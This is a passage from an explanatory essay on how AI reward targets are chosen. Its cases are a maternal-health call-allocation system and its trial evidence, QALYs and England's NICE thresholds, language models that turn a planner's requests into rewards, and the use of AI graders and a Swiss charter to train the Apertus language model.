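The first field study ran for seven weeks from April 2021. Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups of nearly equal size. In one group, a two-stage version of the system chose about 225 women a week for a call. In another, staff called the same number each week in order of enrolment. The charity did not initiate calls to the third group. All three groups kept receiving the automated messages.

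The researchers counted "engagement drops", meaning weeks of listening lost compared with the start of the study. The group without calls lost 1,944. The group that the algorithm served lost 622 fewer, or 32 per cent (p = 0.044). The group called in order of enrolment lost only 101 fewer, which could easily be chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The difference between the two ways of choosing whom to call was not significant (p = 0.098).

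The 32 per cent is a share of the decline in listening, which was small to begin with. The group without calls started with 3,661 women listening. If they had all continued, they would have listened for about 25,600 weeks in total, so 622 extra weeks is an increase of 2 or 3 per cent. That is still a reasonable result for fewer than 1,600 phone calls, and better than the charity's usual method achieved.

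The 32 per cent result was also hard to repeat. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes two follow-up studies in 2022, with 44,000 and 15,000 women, in which the system did not prevent a significant number of drops. In the second, its predictions were more accurate than in 2021 but its results were worse, which supports the argument for decision-focused learning. The follow-up studies also mean that the 32 per cent came from the most successful of three attempts.

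The next trial compared the two training methods. Researchers randomly assigned 9,000 women to three groups of 3,000. Staff phoned 300 women a week for six weeks in each of two groups, and the third group received no calls. Decision-focused learning prevented 31 per cent of the engagement drops seen in the third group, and the two-stage method prevented 10 per cent.

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, later found that the original analysis was statistically unreliable. Standard tests assume that one participant's treatment doesn't depend on another's, but when calls are limited, a woman can lose her place because someone with a higher index enrolled. Boehmer and colleagues instead compared the women whom staff phoned with those in the control group whom the algorithm would have chosen. Over ten weeks, they could not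 establish any average benefit from the two-stage method's calls, and the evidence of benefit from decision-focused calls was borderline.

The results were clearer for the women whom the decision-focused system chose first. Calls to them had a significant effect, which seemed to last for months. This fits the trial's design, because staff eventually phoned 60 per cent of each treated group and by the later weeks had reached women for whom a call did little. Good ranking matters most when calls are scarce, as they are in the charity's normal work. There is therefore reasonable evidence that SAHELI can raise listening, though the size of the effect varies a good deal between studies.

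### Did more listening improve health?

ARMMAN had grounds for choosing listening as its proxy. Two earlier studies of mMitra, one of them a randomised trial co-written by the charity's founder, Aparna Hegde, found that the messages improved mothers' knowledge of infant care, and the trial also reported heavier babies. But those studies tested the messages themselves, and SAHELI depends on a narrower claim, that a woman who already receives the messages benefits from hearing somewhat more of them.

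*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) found that a live call led women to listen for only about 7 seconds longer per message. Over the next 12 messages, that came to 89 seconds, or about one extra message. When health workers surveyed the women, those who had been phoned did slightly better on most questions, but the overall difference was not significant. It was also not significant (p = 0.13) when the researchers compared only the women whose listening had improved with similar women from the control group.

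The team redesigned the survey and tried again. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) began with 34,453 women who registered between October and December 2023, in three monthly cohorts. The team randomly split each cohort into a treated half and a comparison half, and the algorithm chose 4,495 women from each half. Health workers phoned only the women chosen from the treated half. The women chosen from the other half were a suitable comparison because the algorithm had selected them in the same way. Listening rose by 3.6 per cent in the treated group and fell by 8.5 per cent in the comparison group.

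From June 2024, health workers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to interviewed 701 women from the treated half and 850 from the other. The researchers reported their main results for the first two cohorts. The table shows the three answers they highlighted, then four others.

| Answer | Not phoned | Phoned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes iron pills after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
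| Takes calcium pills after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Can name the pill that prevents anaemia | 45.7% | 43.1% | 0.473 |
| Says a baby should be fed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.103 |
| Has heard the messages regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.663 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present all three highlighted answers as significant improvements, although the result for iron misses the usual threshold. The women whom staff had phoned did worse on night feeding, and that result came almost as close to the threshold as the one for iron. It is not good evidence that the calls discouraged night feeding, and the iron result deserves much the same caution.

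The published results for these two cohorts include 22 comparisons, which makes this worse. If the calls had changed nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance of two or more p-values below 0.05. A common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. This lowers it to 0.0023, and none of the p-values is below that.

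The differences appeared in pills taken after delivery, where the messages were most likely to matter, because clinics in India already urge pregnant women to take supplements but health workers give little advice about them after the birth. Verma and colleagues also describe these pills as the focus of the study in their five-year account. This is a reasonable defence of the results, but both would miss the corrected threshold of 0.025 even if iron and calcium were the only two comparisons. The best estimate for calcium is a gain of six percentage points, and the data are compatible with anything from about half a point to 12.

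The birth-weight result has the lowest p-value and is the hardest to interpret. The researchers treat it as a sign that mothers were monitoring their babies' health, but about 99 per cent of women in both groups said they knew the weight. Women scored a point on the follow-up question only if the weight they reported was 2.5 kilograms or more, the usual cut-off for low birth weight, so a mother who correctly remembered 2.2 kilograms scored zero. The question therefore measured the birth weights that mothers reported. If the result is taken literally, low birth weight was almost a third less common among women whom a health worker had phoned once during pregnancy. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one call, especially as the two groups took iron and calcium in pregnancy at nearly the same rates.

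The survey found no significant difference in the third cohort. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that these women already listened more than the others, even without calls, and that the messages repeat important advice, so hearing a few more added little. This may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the results. If it is right, a regular listener learns little from another week, and SAHELI should not earn the same 1 for that week as for the first week a woman has listened in months.

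### Who was in the comparison?

The design has another weakness, which more interviews would not fix. The algorithm chose 4,495 women in the treated half, and the researchers surveyed only women from among the 3,469 who answered the health worker's call. They did not filter the other half this way, because nobody had phoned those women. People who answer calls from health workers may also be more likely to take their pills. Random assignment would have balanced this difference across the two halves, but dropping the women who didn't answer undid some of that balance.

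Dasgupta and colleagues excluded women who did not answer the health worker's call because they had not received the intervention, and including them would dilute its effect. They then matched women in the two groups by Whittle index, which takes account of background and past listening. But the index may not capture whether a woman answers a health worker's call. Surveying everyone the algorithm had chosen, whether or not they answered, would have kept the comparison fair. About 77 per cent answered, so the researchers could then have divided the difference between the groups by 0.77 to estimate the effect on those who did, assuming an unanswered call has no effect.

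The survey also depends on women's own reports, with no pill counts to check them against. A woman who remembers a friendly health worker encouraging her to follow the charity's advice may be more willing to tell an interviewer that she does. Not telling the interviewers who was in which group doesn't prevent this, because the women know whether a health worker called them.

Even if the extra calcium is real, listening may not be the cause. During live calls, health workers can give advice as well as encourage women to listen to the recordings, and one conversation with a trained person could easily do more than 89 seconds of recorded messages. In that case, the calls would have helped those mothers, but the charity still wouldn't know whether listening is a good measure of the calls' benefit. To separate the two effects, researchers could phone some women only to encourage listening and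 phone others for the same number of minutes to give health advice.

The researchers draw stronger conclusions than the survey supports. Dasgupta and colleagues write that their paper "compellingly demonstrates" that such calls can improve health behaviour, and Verma and colleagues hold that greater engagement "translates directly" into such improvements. The survey is consistent with a modest benefit and also with none. Still, most deployers never test their proxy, and this team published enough detail for others to see where the test fell short.

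In *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024) designed a system for Kilkari, a much larger Indian government programme that ARMMAN runs, with over 3 million active subscribers at a time. They found that women's behaviour depended on more than the previous week, so they dropped the two-state model but kept listening time as the reward. Kilkari automatically removes women who hear less than a quarter of the messages for six weeks, and by their count, more than half of those who enrolled in the state of Odisha in January 2022 were gone within six months. Raising a woman's listening therefore at least keeps her in the programme, whether or not it improves her health.

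### When the proxy overlooks need

ARMMAN's staff raised a different objection. Even if listening always improved health, it might help some mothers more than others. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAHELI gave similar priority to mothers at very different levels of risk. The charity's own risk score adds one point each for little schooling, low income and not owning the phone. Many calls went to women with a score of 0 or 1, who tend to have other sources of help.

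Jain and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the reward. They gave low-risk women the same reward whether or not they listened, so calling them could gain nothing. In simulation, calls did move to high-risk women, but 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of receiving one. Within that group, the algorithm still favored the women whose listening a call would raise most. The researchers got better results by letting a manager state a goal, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk women, and having a program compute rewards that would produce that pattern. This left only seven high-risk women with no chance of a call. Later work on restless bandits has used language models to rewrite the reward from a manager's plain-language instructions.

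The best-known case of a health proxy that overlooked need is described in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The software ranked patients by how much their treatment was likely to cost. Cost is easy to find in billing records, and sick people generally cost more. But Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, partly because they had more trouble getting it. They cost about $1,800 a year less, so the software treated them as healthier than they were. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Closing that gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those above the score from 18 to 47 per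 cent.

The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so better predictions would not have helped. The error was choosing cost as the thing to predict. Listening could mislead ARMMAN in a similar way. A woman who has to borrow her husband's phone may not listen more after a call, however much she wants to, so the disadvantage that puts her at risk also lowers her index. But unlike low spending, which was a false sign of good health, a low index may correctly show that a phone call won't solve her problem. She may need a home visit instead. In Kilkari, listening rose 16 per cent after visits from community health workers, compared with 5 per cent after automated reminders.

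The American case was also quicker to fix. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the software's manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84 per cent. New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. The manufacturer could change the target quickly because the patients' diagnoses were already in the same records as their bills. ARMMAN's call logs record only how long someone listened, so the charity has to phone the mothers to ask about pills or birth weights.

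## How can benefits to different people be put on one scale?

SAHELI's reward counts a week of listening as 1 for every woman, whether she owns her phone or borrows her husband's. ARMMAN's staff thought some women's weeks should count for more, but it is hard to decide how much more. A shop can compare painkillers with reading glasses by what customers pay, but a public health service that doesn't want to favour people with money needs another unit.

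### The quality-adjusted life year

Health economists built one called the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. It is a year in full health, or any stretch of life that people judge equally good. Each state of health has a weight *q*, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. For someone who spends *t*₁ years in one state and *t*₂ years in the next, the total is:

QALYs = *q*₁*t*₁ + *q*₂*t*₂ + …

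Four years at a weight of 0.5 therefore count the same as two years in full health. A treatment's benefit is the total with it minus the total without it. Agencies usually count later years slightly less than earlier ones, but the examples below don't include this adjustment.

The weights come from surveys of the public. A widely used questionnaire, the EQ-5D, describes health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In a "time trade-off" interview, a member of the public imagines living for ten years in one of these states. The interviewer offers shorter lives in full health until the respondent finds one that is as good as the ten years. If that life lasts seven years, the respondent's weight for the state is 0.7. Researchers ask a few thousand people about a sample of states and estimate the weights for the rest statistically. Some states get a weight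 below 0, meaning that people on average thought them worse than being dead.

Suppose a health service can spend £1 million on one of two programmes. Physiotherapy would raise the weight of 500 people with back pain from 0.7 to 0.8 for two years. A cancer drug would give ten people four more years each, at a weight of 0.8.

| Programme | People | QALYs for each | Total QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
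| Physiotherapy | 500 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 100 | £10,000 |
| Cancer drug | 10 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 32 | £31,250 |

By this measure physiotherapy does three times as much good, although each physiotherapy patient gains the equivalent of only about ten healthy weeks and the cancer patients lose four years of life. Adding up QALYs assumes that enough small benefits can outweigh a few large ones. Many people doubt this assumption, and the surveys do not test it, because respondents compare lives they might lead themselves.

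### England's threshold

A health service can't compare every treatment with every other, so it needs a limit on what it will pay for a QALY. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises England's NHS on which treatments to buy. In April 2026 it raised its standard threshold for new medicines from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000, the first change since its creation 26 years earlier. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains how committees used the old range. A medicine was supposed to cost less than £20,000 per QALY. Between £20,000 and £30,000, committees also considered factors such as uncertainty and how innovative the drug was, and above £30,000 they considered it not cost-effective. The cancer drug in the table would have been too expensive under the old range but falls within the new one.

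In principle, the threshold represents what other patients lose when the NHS spends money on a new drug. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) points out that the old range came from early judgement rather than evidence, and that later studies put the cost of producing one more QALY in the NHS at about £13,000. At that rate, taking £1 million from other care to fund the cancer drug would lose about 77 QALYs and gain 32.

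*Prescription Drugs* (Merron, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, described the government's increase in the threshold as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. The increase was not a response to new evidence on this point. In return, British medicines and medical devices enter the American market free of tariffs for three years, according to BMJ Group (2026). Ministers also took the power to set the threshold themselves. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the figure "a matter of public policy" because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered the department's consultation, 76 per cent opposed letting NICE change its procedures without consultation to match a minister's direction.

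Elected ministers have a good claim to decide how much to spend on medicines. But when the threshold reflects a trade negotiation, a committee can no longer use it to judge whether a drug does more good than the care it replaces. An analysis published by BMJ Group estimates that the deal will divert about £45 billion from other NHS care and cause 229,000 extra deaths by 2036, unless the government provides new money. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that this estimate omits any health benefit from the extra medicines, and that the same method would attribute over 100,000 deaths to recent pay rises for hospital doctors. The first objection is sound, although NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated and expects only three to five more approvals a year. The critique also mentions that the health department's impact assessments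 use £15,000 per QALY. The government therefore assumes that the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000, while allowing NICE to recommend new drugs that cost more than twice that per QALY.

The patients who benefit from higher NICE thresholds are easier to count than those who will wait longer for other care, whom nobody can name. In November 2026 the drug industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the new range of NICE thresholds (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

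### Disability, age and severity

Critics have objected to the QALY itself for much longer. Suppose one of the ten cancer patients also has a spinal injury, giving her a weight of 0.5 instead of the others' 0.8. Four more years of life then count as 2 QALYs for her and 3.2 for each of the others. The drug extends her life by as much as theirs, but her survival counts for less because she is disabled. For this reason, the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars a federally backed research institute from using a cost-per-QALY threshold.

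Giving her life a weight of 1 would remove the unfairness, but then a treatment that cured her injury would count for nothing. Asking disabled people to set the weights has a milder form of the same problem. They often rate their own lives higher than the public does, which would raise the value of keeping them alive but lower the value of curing them. One option is to use two scales. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit, also reports a measure that gives every added year of life the same weight, whoever gains it, and uses quality weights only for improvements in health.

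The objection about age is that saving a 30-year-old's life produces more QALYs than saving an 80-year-old's. The formula doesn't penalize age itself, since a year of pain relief counts the same for both. Some philosophers and economists defend the difference by arguing that an 80-year-old has already had a "fair innings". Others reply that the 80-year-old has as much right to the rest of her life as anyone, however short it is.

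Unweighted QALYs also don't account for severity. Lifting someone from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as much as lifting someone from 0.8 to 1, though most people would help the first person before the second. NICE has responded to this objection more directly than to the other two. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7. Its committees estimate how much healthy life patients lose compared with other people of the same age, both in total and as a share of the healthy life they would otherwise have had, and use whichever measure gives the larger multiplier. Using the share protects older patients, who have fewer years to lose. For the cancer drug, a multiplier of 1.2 lowers the cost per QALY from £31,250 to about £26,000, and 1.7 lowers it to about £18,400.

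NICE makes other exceptions. It can accept a higher price where a disease involves large health inequalities, as it did for a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, and its threshold for ultra-rare diseases runs from £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY. These choices are defensible, but if the NHS pays £200,000 for one QALY in a rare disease, it gives up about 15 QALYs elsewhere, at £13,000 each.

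### From a sentence to a reward

An AI reward also needs weights like these, but there may be no committee to debate them. When ARMMAN wants to favour a group of mothers, someone has to rewrite SAHELI's reward and check which women would then get calls. Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*. A health planner types a request, such as to favour older mothers. A language model, Google's Gemini Pro, takes the request and a list of the facts on record about each woman, and writes candidate rewards as short formulas in code. For each candidate, a program works out whom staff would phone, simulates the results, and tabulates the weeks of listening by age, income and schooling. The language model uses these tables to pick the candidate that best fits the request, which then serves as an example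 when it writes the next batch. Behari and colleagues call this step reflection.

The researchers tested the Decision-Language Model on 16 requests, in a simulation based on records of 7,668 mothers. For each request, they also wrote a reward by hand and treated it as the correct interpretation. They scored results on a scale where 0 matches phoning women at random and 1 matches using the handwritten reward. The model averaged 0.93, or 0.87 without reflection, while the ordinary reward, which treats all women alike, averaged 0.57. The model has never been used to choose real calls, and the researchers tested it only in English.

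The formulas for favouring older mothers show what the sentence did not specify. In the rewards below, *s* is 1 in a week when a woman listens and 0 otherwise.

| Author of the reward | Formula | Older woman's week | Other woman's week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0.1*s* + 2*s* × (oldest group) | 2.1 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Model, first attempt | 0.6*s* + 0.4*s* × (oldest group) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
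| Model, after reflection | *s* + 0.2*s* × (oldest group) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

All three follow the instruction, but the first justifies losing twenty weeks of other women's listening to gain one week of an older woman's, while the last does not justify losing two. A score near 1 means the system came close to the researchers' interpretation of the instruction, but the instruction gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 21. A planner who saw on the screen that one week of an older woman's listening counts as 21 weeks of another woman's might well choose a different ratio.

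### Choosing between groups

The problem gets worse when a planner names two groups. Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that the Decision-Language Model sometimes helped one group a great deal while leaving the other worse off than before, even when a candidate better for both was available. Their Social Choice Language Model writes candidates the same way, but a separate selector makes the final choice instead of the language model. The selector gives each candidate one score for each group and combines the scores using a welfare rule that the planner chooses. A welfare rule is a formula for turning several people's or groups' benefits into one number.

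Suppose three rewards would produce these gains for two groups:

| Reward | First group | Second group | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | **10** | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6.5 | 3 | 9.5 | **19.5** | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

A planner who maximises the sum chooses A, one who maximises the product chooses B, and one who maximises the minimum chooses C. They agree on every fact about the three rewards, so better data could not resolve their disagreement. Summing, which is also how QALYs are combined, suits a planner who cares only about the total. A planner who maximises the minimum gives absolute priority to the group that gains least, and would prefer (4, 4) to (100, 3.9). Under the product, doubling one group's gain makes up for halving the other's.

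The rules also differ in how much they depend on a common scale. Suppose we record the second group's gains in a unit a tenth the size, so that 1, 3 and 4 become 10, 30 and 40. The sum is now largest for C and the minimum is largest for A, the reverse of before, while the product is still largest for B. A planner who doubts that the two groups' scores are comparable therefore has a reason to use the product. But the product makes sense only when every score is positive, and a reward can leave a group worse off.

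Verma and colleagues mostly score a candidate by simulation. They build a reward for each group alone and measure how much of it the candidate earns, as a percentage change from the ordinary reward. They also prove that if every score is within a factor of 0.9 of the truth, the chosen candidate achieves at least 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the best result available under the chosen rule.

They then simulated 2,100 women and 210 calls a week for 12 weeks, using 12 requests that each named two groups. The results are averages over 180 cases.

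| Method | Sum of the two groups' changes in listening | Change for the group that did less well |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Social Choice Language Model, sum | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Social Choice Language Model, product | +20.6% | +2.1% |
| Social Choice Language Model, minimum | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Sum, with a language model giving the scores | +8.7% | −6.5% |

The separate selector clearly helped, provided that the scores came from simulation. The better rule depended on who counted as poor, which the request had not specified. The minimum rule looks worse when "low income" or "old" means only the single most extreme bracket, because it gave up almost half the total gain and did nothing for the group it is meant to protect. But when Verma and colleagues counted the three most extreme brackets, the group that did less well lost 2.0 per cent under the minimum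 rule and 4.4 per cent under the sum. The minimum rule also had the better combined total, at −0.4 against −3.4 per cent.

Favouring some women also leaves others worse off. Rewards chosen by the sum rule reduced total listening by 5.4 per cent compared with the ordinary reward. Adding total listening to the list of goals shrank the loss to 3.9 per cent, but it also reduced the favoured groups' gain from 13.1 to 8.9 per cent. Adding a goal to leave the distribution unchanged for characteristics that the planner hadn't mentioned cut unintended shifts by about two thirds without reducing the favoured groups' gain. Putting the same request into the Decision-Language Model's instructions barely reduced the shifts and eliminated the gain.

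All these percentages describe an artificial population. The women's behaviour without calls came from ARMMAN's records, but the researchers invented the effects of calls and made them depend on age, income and schooling. The results support choosing the rule separately from writing the rewards, but they don't show how much any group of real mothers would gain.

### When the instruction is ambiguous

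A selector can't correct a misreading of the request. Behari and colleagues included a request to favour "technically challenged" mothers, meaning women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. The model's first formula also rewarded women who could not read and women who took evening calls. After reflection, the model wrote a formula that required both a husband's phone and registration through a charity or clinic. A sample of the system's output in Verma and colleagues' paper contains a plainer mistake. The request was to focus on young mothers, but the formula rewards only women who left school between the sixth and ninth grades.

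Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, tried to make a model more cautious about such readings. They fine-tuned a small open model on pairs of rewards using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. A judge compared each pair ten times, and their version of DPO discounts close verdicts. If the judge prefers one reward with probability *q* and the model agrees, training replaces *q* with *q* − √(ρ*q*(1 − *q*)), where a larger ρ means more caution. At ρ = 0.1, a nine-to-one verdict falls from 0.9 to about 0.81, so the model still learns from it. A six-to-four verdict falls from 0.6 to about 0.45, which is close to the 0.5 that would mean no preference.

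The most cautious version scored 5,797 when measured by handwritten rewards, compared with 5,465 for ordinary DPO and 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model with a newer Gemini. Kim and colleagues call their method comparable to the Decision-Language Model, but it did worse on both of their measures. Its practical advantages are that a charity can run the small model on its own machines, keep mothers' data private and skip the repeated simulations.

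The caution also had limits. When asked to favour young and elderly women, the model trained with ordinary DPO added bonuses for little schooling and low income. The cautious model dropped the income bonus but kept the schooling bonus, which nobody had requested. The judge was also a language model, so the cases it found close may not be the ones on which health workers would disagree. For a charity that changes its priorities a few times a year, it would be cheaper and safer to show the planner two readings of her request and ask which she meant.

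### What no scale contains

Once people have agreed on the weights, a planner can use a common scale to compare treatments and find, for example, that the physiotherapy produces more QALYs than the cancer drug. The planner also has to apply the same standard to every disease, whether or not it has a famous campaigner. A common scale makes vague disagreements precise, so people can debate whether the multiplier for a severe illness should be 1.7 or 3. People still have to choose the weights, the threshold and the welfare rule, and who has the right to choose them is a separate question.

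Some goods are hard to put on the scale. The EQ-5D has no question about dignity, so a hospital that washes patients behind a curtain scores the same as one that washes them in view of the ward, unless the embarrassment shows up as anxiety. Trust is partly measurable, because people who lose it stop answering the phone, but the loss may harm a programme run by someone else. Suppose a health line could get each woman to listen for an extra week by falsely presenting the recorded voice as her own doctor's. Its figures would improve, but when the women found out, they might be less willing to trust next year's vaccination campaign.

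A deployer can handle such cases with a fixed rule, such as a ban on impersonating doctors, and optimise only within it. The deployer then doesn't have to say how many QALYs a lie is worth, but still faces a trade-off, because the ban means some loss of listening and perhaps of health. The planner should know roughly how large these losses are, since a rule that loses a few hours of listening is easier to defend than one that leads to deaths. NICE likewise leaves its final recommendations to committees that consider more than cost.

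## How is a publicly funded language model given its training target?

The builders of a general language model don't know who will use it or for what, whereas ARMMAN knows which mothers it is trying to reach, so its staff can at least argue about how much each woman's week of listening should count. Anyone can download Apertus for free. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre first released it in September 2025. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to prepare local political news, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5*. A faithful translation and a useful news digest serve different missions, and neither user has to pay for the model, so the builders trained Apertus to give good answers in general and had to find someone to judge which answers were good.

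The Apertus project mostly used other AI models to give its language model a training target. *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), a set of slides by one of the project's leaders, describes Apertus's behaviour as trained "without direct human feedback". The project published its data, its code and the instructions for its AI graders, so outsiders can follow the method in unusual detail.

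### Two routes to a score

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version learned from graded answers. The team took most of its prompts (user questions and requests) from a collection made for OLMo, the American non-profit model. It then used Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort them into controversial prompts, where a good answer depends on the reader's ideology, and ordinary ones, which have one correct answer whatever the reader believes. With some prompts added from other collections, the team had 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

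For ordinary prompts, the team used a ready-made reward model from the developer Skywork that ranked highly on standard tests. Skywork had fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from the American company Meta, on 26 million pairs of answers that people and AI had graded together. An academic project with no paying users could hardly repeat that work. At a minute per pair, people would have needed about 240 working years to compare them all without AI.

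The team didn't trust such a model on controversial prompts, because people's preferences about AI answers differ between countries. It wrote the Swiss AI Charter, a document of just over two pages that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Its 11 articles cover:

1. response quality
2. knowledge and reasoning standards
3. respectful communication
4. preventing harm
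5. resolving value conflicts
6. the limits of professional competence
7. collective decision-making
8. autonomy and personal boundaries
9. long-term orientation and sustainability
10. human agency
11. the AI's identity and limits

Most of the articles would suit any chatbot. Article 7, which favours fair and constructive group decisions, has more to do with Swiss politics. Each article has three to nine numbered clauses. Under Article 10, for example, people must keep ultimate control, the system must not express interests of its own, and its answers should not encourage unhealthy dependence. The team also surveyed Swiss residents, who mostly agreed with the articles.

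Qwen3-32B served as the judge. It read the whole charter, a question and an answer, and rated the answer from 1 to 9. The answer's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen assigned to each, rather than the single most likely rating. For example, probabilities of 20 per cent for 6, 50 per cent for 7 and 30 per cent for 8 give a score of 7.1. Qwen then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

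The charter does not assign weights to its articles. Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether to stop taking her antidepressants. Article 6 favours explaining the risks without giving medical advice, Article 8 favours respecting her choice, and Article 4 might favour telling her firmly not to stop without seeing a doctor. Article 5 favours openness about such conflicts, but the judge, Qwen, must still decide how much each consideration counts. The clauses are numbered so that the judge can base its ratings on particular passages. But the scoring prompt required Qwen to reply with only a number, without thinking or explaining, so nobody can look up which clause lowered an answer's score.

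Sorting the prompts also involves a judgement about values, because the charter judge never scores a prompt that Qwen marks as ordinary. A question about whether nuclear power is safe, for example, could plausibly count as ordinary or not. The team checked the sorting against 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, and it matched 73 per cent of them. Two volunteers agreed with each other only 66 per cent of the time, so the sorting could hardly have been much more accurate.

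### From scores to training

A reward model's raw scores are hard to compare across questions, since a 4 might be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Apertus's builders therefore used percentiles. Before this stage of training, they had Apertus write ten reference answers to each prompt and scored them. The quantile reward *R* of any other answer is the share of those ten that score no higher, so an answer that scores at least as high as seven of them gets 0.7.

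The training method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization, adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

(*R* − *β* ln *Z* − *β* ln(*p*/*p*₀))²

Here *p* is the probability that the model now gives to the whole answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The last term is zero for an answer whose probability hasn't changed. *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour, and a smaller *β* allows larger changes. *Z* is a correction that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. It is usually hard to calculate, but here it equals *β*(e^(1/*β*) − 1) because a random answer from the original model is equally likely to fall at any percentile.

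The loss is zero when *p* = *p*₀ × e^(*R*/*β*)/*Z*. The team divided *β* by the length of each answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, the loss pulls an answer's probability towards these targets:

| Quantile reward | Target for the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 33 times as likely as before |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times as likely |
| 0.8 | 24 times less likely |
| 0.7 | 660 times less likely |

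The loss makes an answer that scores 0.7 much less likely. Only answers that match or beat about nine tenths of the model's own attempts become more likely. Training moves toward these targets in small steps and may stop well short of them. For each ordinary prompt, the team kept only two answers, one that had outscored all ten references and one from roughly the bottom fifth.

Percentiles give every question the same scale, but they discard the size of the differences between scores. If all ten reference answers recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, an answer that recommends a slightly less dangerous one can still receive the maximum score of 1.0. Even if the reward model gave all of these answers very low scores, the loss would not reflect that.

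### Inherited preferences

Schlag argues in his slides that countries should build their own models because whoever trains a model decides its values and refusals. The same is true of models used as graders. Alibaba's choices about how Qwen should behave influenced which answers Qwen rated highly, and Meta's and Skywork's choices influenced the reward model. Llama and Qwen models also wrote many of the answers that Apertus learned from. The team removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from the fine-tuning data so that Apertus would not misstate its origins, but deleting names could not remove other developers' preferences.

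Nobody has shown how much these preferences changed Apertus. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported for the Swiss broadcaster's international service that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. The graders may have contributed to these biases, as may the web pages that both Apertus and the commercial models learned from. To separate the two, researchers could repeat the final stage of training with graders from a different developer, keep everything else the same, and compare the answers. An outside group could do this without permission because Apertus's builders released their code and intermediate versions of the model.

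The published validation of the charter judge doesn't settle this question. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse, then checked whether the judge's scores followed the known order of quality. Comparing answers in pairs did slightly better than rating them one at a time, so the team added pairwise comparisons for the top five.

Testing the judge on spoiled answers is a sensible check that it can recognise a bad answer. But on controversial questions, two well-written answers can reflect different values. One answer on assisted dying might stress the patient's choice and another the protection of vulnerable people. The test doesn't show which of these the judge would score higher, or whether Swiss readers of the charter would agree. Qwen also wrote the spoiled answers used to test its own judgement. If it rates an evasive answer about Chinese politics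 as balanced, it won't produce evasion when asked to make an answer worse, and the test won't reveal the problem. A better test would give a few hundred residents the charter and real pairs of answers, then compare their choices with the judge's. Where the residents split evenly, there would be no correct score for the judge to match.

### Apertus 1.5

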